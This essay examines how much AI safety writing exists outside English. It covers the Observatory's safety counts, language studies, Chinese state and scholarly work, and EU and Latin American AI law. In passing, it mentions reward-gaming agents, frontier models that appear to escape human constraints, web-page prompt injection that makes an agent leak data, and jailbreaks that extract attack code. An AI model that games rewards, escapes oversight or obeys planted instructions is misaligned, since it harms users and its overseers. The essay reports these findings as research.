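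The Observatory publishes an open dataset that labels the language of each work's title and abstract and whether the work concerns AI safety. A researcher could use it to count safety papers with a Chinese title and an English abstract, which would give a rough minimum for academic safety writing in Chinese. The dataset can't give the full number because it leaves the safety label blank for works with neither an English title nor an English abstract.

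### Why the Observatory's percentages differ

The Observatory has put the US share of safety articles at 40%, 30% and 21% in successive editions. The first two rows below come from its posts *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Period | All safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of most-cited | Chinese share of most-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
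| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The current edition's country page gives no total, but it can be estimated from the rounded shares. The 11,829 US articles are listed as 21%, which could be anything from 20.5% to 21.5%, so the total is between 55,000 and 57,700. Doing the same for the other nine countries on the page narrows the range slightly, to between 55,000 and 57,500.

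The 30% figure appears twice in the table, with different denominators. It is the US share of all safety articles in the middle row and of the most-cited tenth in the bottom row. The Observatory also says that safety makes up about 2% of all AI articles, of which *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million for 2017 to 2022.

Missing country data lowers every country's share, because articles without it stay in the total but aren't counted for any country. The ten leading countries' counts add up to 31,796, even with joint papers counted more than once, so at least 42% of the articles have no recorded author in any of the ten. Some of these articles come from other countries, but many probably lack country data. If a quarter of all the articles lacked it, the US share of the rest would be 28% instead of 21%.

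The drop from 40% to 21% is also not a reliable measure of any real American decline. Thirty percent of 45,000 articles is 13,500 US articles, but the next edition has only 11,829. US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count. It probably fell because the Observatory had rebuilt its data on authors' employers between the two editions. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the Observatory warned that corrected affiliations would lower some counts. It also dropped a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of its publications, though it found that this affected regions fairly evenly.

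### What counts as a safety article

The Observatory defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes alignment, robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. It usually excludes the responsible production of training data, unless that affects how the system performs, so a study of trauma among Nairobi's data labellers would probably not count. Research on public policy is less likely to qualify, and an article on how AI might destabilise governments would not. The count therefore covers technical safety work better than work that treats safety as a matter of labour or social stability, even in English.

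A classifier applies this definition. In tests, 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety (its precision), and it caught 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). If those rates held for all 56,000 articles, about 15,000 would be false alarms, and the classifier would have missed about 10,000 safety articles. These errors nearly cancel out in the total but may still distort the counts for individual countries.

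A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, treats fairness, truthfulness and reliability as separate from safety. It found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Only 26 of those safety papers were about policy and governance. Part of the gap exists because the Observatory covers far more than three conferences.

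Newer figures put China ahead of the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts "responsible AI" papers at six conferences. In 2024 the United States had 788 and China 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States 394. The report calls this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall, but such a sharp reversal in one year could also reflect a change in how papers were matched to countries. These conferences publish in English, so even a real Chinese lead would add almost no safety writing in Chinese.

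### Which languages safety researchers study

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted languages instead of countries in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched for "safe" and "safety" in the abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. They found nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as unrelated to language-model safety.

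The team then sorted the remaining papers by whether they studied only English, only one non-English language, or several languages. If a paper didn't name its languages, they looked up the datasets it used. They checked the labels using sets of 20 papers that two people had labelled separately. Agreement on whether a paper covered any language besides English averaged 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

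| Year | English only | Another language or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 78% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the language gap is widening. The absolute gap did widen, from 5 papers to 83, as the field grew more than twentyfold. But the English-only share was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, and the earlier years have too few papers to establish a trend.

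English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Other languages mostly appeared in large comparisons with little detail on any one of them. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) didn't name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. The papers that didn't name it presented findings about English as findings about language models in general, a small example of the universality problem in the research literature.

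The 78% could be too low or too high for the whole field. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they considered them the most linguistically diverse, so English may be more dominant elsewhere. But their two search words miss papers on hate speech or disinformation that never mention safety, and many of those may concern other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which a similar share of safety datasets, 113 of 144 (78.5%), were only in English.

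None of this measures the language people write in. A paper on Hausa or Chinese at these venues is normally in English, so it adds to the English part of a corpus. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on safety in languages with little digital text. They searched for papers using English terms such as "jailbreak" and "low-resource", which a paper written in Hausa would be unlikely to contain.

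Records of AI harms have a similar gap. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case by hand, logged 362 incidents in 2025, and Stanford HAI warns that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in several languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Automation probably accounts for much of the difference, so the comparison can't show how many incidents an English-only search misses.

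### Estimating safety text in a corpus

There appears to be no published count of AI safety documents by language in a pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues have a labelled corpus of AI safety literature, but it can't show how much safety text a pretraining corpus contains in each language. The available counts are broken down by language but not by subject. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that FineWeb2 has more than 4 billion documents outside English, including 605 million in Russian and 332 million in French. All African languages together make up less than 0.5%, or at most about 23 million documents.

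Combining a language's total with the share of its text that is about AI safety would give an estimate:

safety tokens = total tokens × fraction about AI safety × fraction surviving filters

The total here is the amount of text before filtering. Anyone who starts from an already filtered corpus, such as FineWeb2, should leave out the last term to avoid counting the filtering twice. The last term should also be specific to safety writing, because a filter may keep news articles but drop forum posts in the same language.

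The figures in this example are illustrative, invented only to show the arithmetic:

| Illustrative figures | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Fraction about AI safety | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| Fraction surviving filters | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Safety tokens | 400 million | 15 million | 20,000 |

English has ten times as many tokens overall as Chinese but about 27 times as much safety text, because modest disadvantages multiply. Compared with Swahili, English has a thousand times as many tokens overall and twenty thousand times as much safety text. Swahili's 20,000 tokens of safety text would be about ten essays of 2,000 tokens each.

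The separate terms also help identify the cause of a shortage. Even if the filters in this example kept every Swahili safety text, there would be only 100,000 tokens. Better filters would help, but most of the shortage would remain until people wrote more in Swahili or crawlers found more existing text.

Errors multiply too. If each of the three Chinese figures could be twice as high or half as high, the result could be anywhere from about 2 million to 120 million tokens. The English lead over Chinese would then be between 3 and 213 times. With the same uncertainty, the lead over Swahili would still be at least 2,500 times. A rough estimate could therefore show that the shortage in Swahili is severe, but not how large the shortage in Chinese is.

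### Keywords, copies and translations

The fraction about AI safety is the hardest term to measure. At 0.005%, someone reading random Chinese pages would get through about 20,000 of them for each one on AI safety. A keyword search is much faster, but its results need correcting:

fraction about AI safety = fraction flagged × precision ÷ recall

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) can mean "safety" or "security", so a search for pages that contain both 安全 and the Chinese term for AI would also find articles on hacking, data protection and security cameras. Georgetown's translators added a note about the double meaning to the title of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a draft from TC260, China's information-security standards committee.

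Suppose, again for illustration, that this search flags 0.1% of Chinese text, that 4% of the flagged text is about AI safety, and that the search finds 80% of all the AI safety text. The corrected fraction is 0.1% × 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.005%, the figure in the table. Without the correction, the estimate for Chinese would be 300 million tokens instead of 15 million, and the gap with English would almost disappear.

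German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also cover both "safety" and "security". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two. Translating an English keyword list word for word would therefore tend to overcount safety writing in these other languages. English lists also return irrelevant papers, which made up 28% of those in Yong and colleagues' search. They miss texts that describe harm without using the word "safety", which could easily include testimony from content moderators.

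A more reliable method would start with pages that mention AI. Speakers of each language would then apply one written definition of AI safety to a sample of the pages that the search flagged and a sample of those it didn't. For each language, the first sample would give the search's precision, and the second would make it possible to estimate its recall. Researchers couldn't use the Observatory's 73.1% precision instead, because its classifier only handles research articles already about AI, and false positives are far more common in a general web crawl.

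Copied text also complicates these counts. If fifty news sites carry the same agency report on a chatbot, the raw crawl contains fifty documents, but only one remains after deduplication. Neither number necessarily matches how often the report appears in training, because some developers repeat widely copied pages. Researchers measuring a model's exposure need to count tokens in the final training mixture, including repeats, while those measuring how much people have written need to count each text once.

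Translations are harder to detect than copies. The Observatory notes that its duplicate matching becomes less reliable when a title or abstract appears in several languages. A count meant to measure viewpoints would also have to record where each text was first written, or translations such as the Chinese version of Dario Amodei's essay would distort it.

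## AI safety writing in Chinese

Researchers in China publish much of their technical work on AI safety in English. The writing in Chinese comes from state think tanks, standards committees, Party journals, university scholars and social platforms. The writers disagree about how serious the danger is and how to reduce it. Some of the most widely read material summarises or translates Western essays.

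### Research papers and company reports

Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most capable models. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported a six-month average of nearly 15 technical papers a month and named 11 research groups, most of them at universities, that produced a substantial part of this work. Concordia's count was about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The near-quadrupling is approximate because it compares a six-month average with a single month's count.

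In 2024, Chinese AI safety research covered much the same topics as a Western lab would, including making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, described a study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested roughly 20 Chinese and Western models, with concerns and results close to those of Western researchers.

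Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026. Judging by the headlines of its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the field's current topics include DeepSeek's work on agents that game their training rewards, a new safety department at ByteDance and the staged release of the GLM-5.3 model. Concordia also runs its own tests of frontier models. Its main finding for early 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

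Chinese developers publish much less about their own models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, but unpublished tests add no Chinese text to training data. American labs release long safety reports with their major models, which add a good deal of English.

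The China AI Safety and Development Association, a national body, launched in February 2025. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

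### What a crawler can reach

Chinese-language safety writing is spread over sites with very different degrees of openness.

| Venue | Usual language | Example | Access for an open-web crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | English | PACEbench, a test of models' hacking ability | Good, where authors post free copies |
| Think-tank and university reports | Chinese, some with English versions | Reports by CAICT, a government think tank | Free PDFs on institutional sites |
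| Academic journals | Chinese, often with English abstracts | *Journal of International Studies* at Peking University | Mixed; some free PDFs |
| Standards documents | Chinese, some with English versions | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Public documents |
| Party journals | Chinese | *Qiushi* | Ordinary web pages that permit indexing |
| WeChat accounts | Chinese | AI Era, Synced | Unmeasured, but other sites carry copies |
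| Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Chinese | Threads on Western essays | Unmeasured |

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, puts a tag on its article pages that allows automated programs to index them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) posts long reports as free PDFs, such as *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance"). A crawler that finds a link to one of these documents can normally fetch it, unless the site's robots.txt file forbids it. A fetched PDF may still not be used in training, because pipelines that extract text from ordinary web pages may skip it.

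No one appears to have published a measurement of how much of WeChat or Zhihu reaches the open archives. Common Crawl misses much of social media, so it probably covers both poorly, although both have large audiences for writing on AI. The WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced each have millions of followers, according to AI Frontiers, and Zhihu hosts the discussions with the most engagement.

AI Era and Synced regularly syndicate their articles to mainstream websites, where a crawler is more likely to find them. Syndication could also increase an article's weight in training, since FineWeb2's method repeats pages that have a moderate number of copies. A scholar's essay that exists only as a PDF on a university server has neither advantage.

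Official Chinese views also reach English-language corpora directly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* links to Chinese and English versions of the Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which calls the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". A developer that trained only on English would still have some access to the government's position, but less access to the arguments that Chinese scholars and officials make to one another.

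### Information security and content control

Much official writing treats AI safety as an extension of information security. CAICT, which works under the industry ministry and helps set national AI standards, has compared Chinese and foreign safety tests and found that they use similar methods to test for different things. Foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests more often check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

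CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found that 6% of the reasoning passages touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. American labs, by contrast, do not usually count politically sensitive speech as a safety failure.

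CAICT's idea of harmful content includes more than politics. ChinAI describes another CAICT report that treats low-quality AI text as pollution of the information environment. The report cites figures from the news platform Jinri Toutiao, which blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content and penalised over 7.81 million repetitive posts.

Cybersecurity gets even more attention. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced jailbreaks, the models refused less than 40% of requests. Ding had earlier concluded from CAICT's public updates that its testing had shrunk mainly to hallucinations, but he later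 wrote that he had missed these assessments. A count based on English summaries will miss much more, since even a specialist who reads Chinese overlooked a major set of results.

Government warnings can also reach a mass audience. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a guide to the risks of the AI agent OpenClaw. The phrase passed 1 million views on the social platform Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The manual warned that the agent could spread misinformation, and the national cybersecurity response team warned of malicious plugins and of hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data.

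The Chinese standards committee TC260 issued a report on AI agents that deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI interprets these proposals as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

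Outside observers disagree about how far this agenda overlaps with Western AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks but objects that the Party's political goals remain central. It calls key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

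### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

The clearest official statement on where loss of control stands among other risks comes from a 58-page report that CAICT released on 24 November 2025. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Concordia AI gives these tiers:

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already present in current systems | None given |
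| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Loss of control or self-awareness in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Limited | Not stated | Often proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

CAICT therefore ranks a data leak above loss of control, even though it considers loss of control far more severe. The ranking makes sense for a regulator that has to decide what to do this year. It is less useful for a danger that might leave no time to respond once the technology matures, which is the main reason people with a Bay Area framing want work on it to start early. CAICT partly accepts that argument and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

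CAICT divides frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and the emergence of self-awareness, and cites AI agents that conversed in a non-human language as evidence for the second. It leaves out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, even though its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers.

The ranking is also a year old. By September 2026 China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to Concordia's newsletter, and TC260 had published version 3.0 of its Safety Governance Framework. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. This doesn't prove that CAICT would now rank the risk higher, but a model whose training data ended in early 2026 would have an outdated picture of what concerns Chinese officials.

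### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published its starkest warning yet about AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), under the byline 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

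The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders. The paragraph first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. In the next paragraph, on inequality, Qing Yuan cites the World Bank and writes that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Many developing countries lack computing power and data in their own languages, so they have little say in the rules that others write.

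The essay addresses a problem that the Bay Area framing also raises, but blames it on slow and fragmented international institutions and on "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It proposes remedies including better tools for detecting risks, firm red lines, permanent human control over AI, and computing power and training for the Global South. It recommends that rival powers start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. It does not list technical alignment separately or call for slower development.

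*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Others may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

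The essay fits what the leadership had already said. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary fast horse, that should run both quickly and steadily. The state news agency Xinhua (新华社) developed the image in *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) ("The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance in the Image of the Fast Horse"), adding that a horse without reins could turn wild and escape its rider. Qing Yuan's closing lines use the same image. In this official framing, control makes speed possible, so a warning about human survival does not contradict a call for rapid development.

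Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, published an extract titled *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). It reproduces the section on risks, including the sentence on human survival, but leaves out the remedies. A corpus that kept both pages would contain the warning twice but the Chinese proposals for addressing it only once.

### Disagreement within China

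Chinese officials and scholars disagree most openly about how fast AI should be developed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other American AI leaders called for a coordinated slowdown. According to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Xi, visiting Washington the same month, said that AI must stay under human control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes most Chinese policymakers as viewing AI as a powerful technology that they can govern.

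Zeng Yi took a more worried view in an interview with the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (*People's Daily*, 2026), saying that safety should come first in developing superintelligence and that it would be better to slow down a little than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. He also doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its behaviour, would work on a superintelligence. He thought it would be safer for such a system to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than to rely on rules that people instil from outside. This is a technical argument about alignment, but his remedy differs from that of Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises human oversight.

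Chinese legal scholars debate who should be able to stop a dangerous AI project. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems. He cited leading scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence, called for strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power, and rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. According to Concordia AI, Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

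International relations scholars dispute the comparisons behind some of these proposals. 苏 and 贾 (Su and Jia, 2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons leads to two mistakes. The first is grouping the two together as disruptive technologies and overlooking how differently they work and cause harm. The second is treating the United States and China as Cold War superpowers, which leaves out everyone else. Both objections would apply to an AI treaty modelled on nuclear arms control.

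Some Chinese AI developers emphasize self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AI with human-level general abilities but not superintelligence. If so, their writing may discuss self-improvement often but not treat it as a danger.

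### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

The best evidence on how Western ideas enter Chinese-language discussion is a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which AI Frontiers published in May 2026. The fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four recent Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles | Share mentioning US–China competition |
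|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping American dominance through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Not given |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A US–China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | 60% |
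| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks from powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | 18% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The fellow estimated that total readership probably exceeded 1 million for "AI 2027" and for Amodei's essay, and was in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. Zhihu threads on "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views, and those on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000. The only state-affiliated organizations to show interest were The Paper, a state media outlet that covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank that discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Technology and financial outlets, including Sina Finance and 21st Century Business Herald, covered all four texts extensively.

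The study classed 85% of the sources, about 52, as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. The fellow describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement, which is a stronger claim, since an editor can summarise an argument without accepting it. The difference may not matter much for training data, because a model can learn the essay's framing from a neutral summary of its problem, causes and remedies.

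Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, mostly in passing, although it is a central theme of all four essays. If the study counted each source under only one essay, the percentages imply that about half of the sources on "Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy" mentioned it. Coverage of Amodei's essay therefore omitted it far more often than coverage of the others.

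The changes ranged from softer wording to cuts. A summary by GuiXing GenAI (硅星GenAI) mentioned "misuse for seizing power" in general terms where Amodei had written about the Chinese government. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era's shortened timeline of "AI 2027" omitted everything about China. The financial outlet Wall Street News dropped the paragraph on the Party from its near-complete translation but kept Amodei's general discussion of authoritarian misuse.

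The fellow attributes most of these omissions to individual writers and editors rather than state orders, because the originals seem to be freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the passages on China. Readers' greater interest in technology than in geopolitics may also have contributed. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has no direct evidence from the editors.

The omissions change what a model could learn from the Chinese versions. Amodei's essay warns about both AI systems and a rival government, but the Chinese summaries often include only the first warning. A corpus of these summaries would contain a Bay Area account of loss of control with much of its American foreign policy removed, rather than an independent Chinese view.

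The study began with four Western essays and looked for Chinese reactions to them, so it can't show what share of all Chinese safety writing repeats Western ideas. The fellow's conclusion that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI dates from May, before Xi's conference speech, Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay.

### Borrowed framings and original work

Other kinds of Chinese text also draw on Western material. In September 2026, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on a story by the American outlet Axios, in which three Anthropic researchers warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report back into English.

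Scholarly and official work can have a similar dependence. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An Analysis of Global AI Governance"), by 葛, 谢 and colleagues (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), surveys research trends using 920 papers from Web of Science, a database made up mostly of English-language publications. The CAICT report that Ding partly translated cites Stanford's AI Index and a German research centre's work on jailbreaks, and lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Sheehan's research on Chinese regulation, which the GovAI fellow cites, describes how academics, journalists and company researchers absorb international debates and bring them into rulemaking.

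More Chinese text in a corpus therefore need not mean more independent views. But not every Chinese warning about loss of control comes from abroad. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in the American journal *Science*, warns of an irreversible loss of human control. Tsinghua University published a full Chinese translation, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, who all hold positions at Tsinghua, helped write the original. Influence also runs from China to the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco who run similar tests on similar models may also reach the same conclusion independently.

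Chinese authors have also produced work with no obvious Western original. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's Approach to Advancing Global AI Safety Governance"), by 刘 and 徐 (Liu and Xu, 2025), builds on Xi's Global Security Initiative, a foreign policy doctrine of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital and Intelligent Governance in the Age of AI"), by 陈 (Chen), quotes the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai alongside Max Weber and calls for a new "Renaissance" to replace the opposing stories of technological utopia and doom. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), by 杨, 陈 and colleagues at Fudan University (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), treats superintelligence as a problem for ethics. Its advisers are almost all from Chinese institutions.

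Some work falls between these and the translations because it grew out of shared discussion. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Impact on International Security"; 鲁, 肖 and colleagues [Lu, Xiao and colleagues], 2026) followed talks in Munich between the contributors' Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The topic came partly from those talks, but the contributors wrote their own analyses, including one on how perceptions of the risk diverge.

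Training pipelines may be less likely to pick up original Chinese work than Chinese summaries of Western essays. Most of the original scholarly texts are long PDFs on university and journal sites, while the summaries are ordinary web pages that other outlets copy. Nobody has compared how often each kind ends up in a corpus. If pipelines favour short, widely copied pages, a developer that adds more Chinese web text without checking who wrote it could add more of Amodei's ideas than Su and Jia's.

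## AI safety writing in Europe and the Global South

European researchers, like Chinese researchers, publish most of their technical AI safety work in English. Law is probably the largest body of European writing on AI risk in other languages, because the EU publishes its legislation in 24 languages. Latin American legislators have borrowed heavily from EU legislation. Organisations in Africa, India and Southeast Asia write mostly in English, often about exclusion, dependence on foreign systems and AI failures in local languages.

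### Research in English, law in 24 languages

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) wrote *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* in English for an American think tank, even though Jared Perlo works at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. They count catastrophic misuse, bias and disrupted labour markets as safety problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is also in English, although its writers include people at the French computing institute Inria, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and the KIRA Center in Berlin.

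Nobody appears to have counted the European safety writing in languages other than English. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, based in Spain, works in Spanish on global catastrophic risks, including those facing Latin America. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, publishes in German as well as English, mainly on discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights. In September 2025, Italy passed its own AI law, which includes prison terms for harmful deepfakes.

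EU law is far easier to find. Every EU regulation appears in all 24 official languages, and each version has equal legal force. The AI Act of 2024 covers the same risks in the same order in Estonian, Maltese and Greek. Much of it is product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, and requires makers of high-risk systems to test and document them before sale, much as makers of lifts or medical devices must. The Act also protects fundamental rights. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition, and classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Only a small part deals with the most capable general-purpose models and the possibility that people could lose control of them.

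Linguists call such matching translations parallel text. They can help a model connect terms such as "human oversight" across languages. In a small language, the Act may also be one of the longest texts on AI risk that a crawler can find. Most other safety writing has no matching translations because no one is legally required to translate it. Translations of the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, an earlier edition of the international report, include executive summaries in Chinese and French.

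The 24 language versions of the EU AI Act all present the same view of AI risk, and the Act's critics have no translation service for their own writing. The campaign group Access Now objects that a risk-based approach conflicts with human rights because it permits some risk to people's rights once a company has met the requirements. Estonian training data could therefore cover the Act in detail but omit this objection.

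### European law in Latin America

Latin American lawmakers have also copied the Act's framing. Levy Daniel (2025) found in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that most AI bills in the region adopt the EU's risk-based approach. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a post by a Brazilian researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Peru's AI law and bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico all cite the EU regulation, and that several copy it word for word in places. The Peruvian law and these bills mostly leave out the regulation's provisions on frontier models. None has a threshold based on computing power or a provision on loss of control, although Brazil's bill mentions systemic risk. The economist Levy Yeyati warns in *Regulating AI on Latin America’s Terms* that the region could become "a regulatory colony of Silicon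 Valley and Brussels".

According to Levy Daniel, ChatGPT wrote an entire Costa Rican bill, including a promise that developers would use "representative and diversified data". The bill is in Spanish and comes from a Latin American legislature, so any count by language or country would include it as local writing.

Most public debate about AI in Latin America concerns bias, job losses, surveillance, data extraction and dependence on foreign AI. Levy Daniel also raises misleading answers in Spanish and the use of Latin Americans' personal data for training under weaker legal protection than Europeans have. People often discuss these problems without calling them "safety". At the Brookings webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Levy Daniel said that Spanish doesn't have a perfect translation of "AI safety" and that the region has no clear definition of it.

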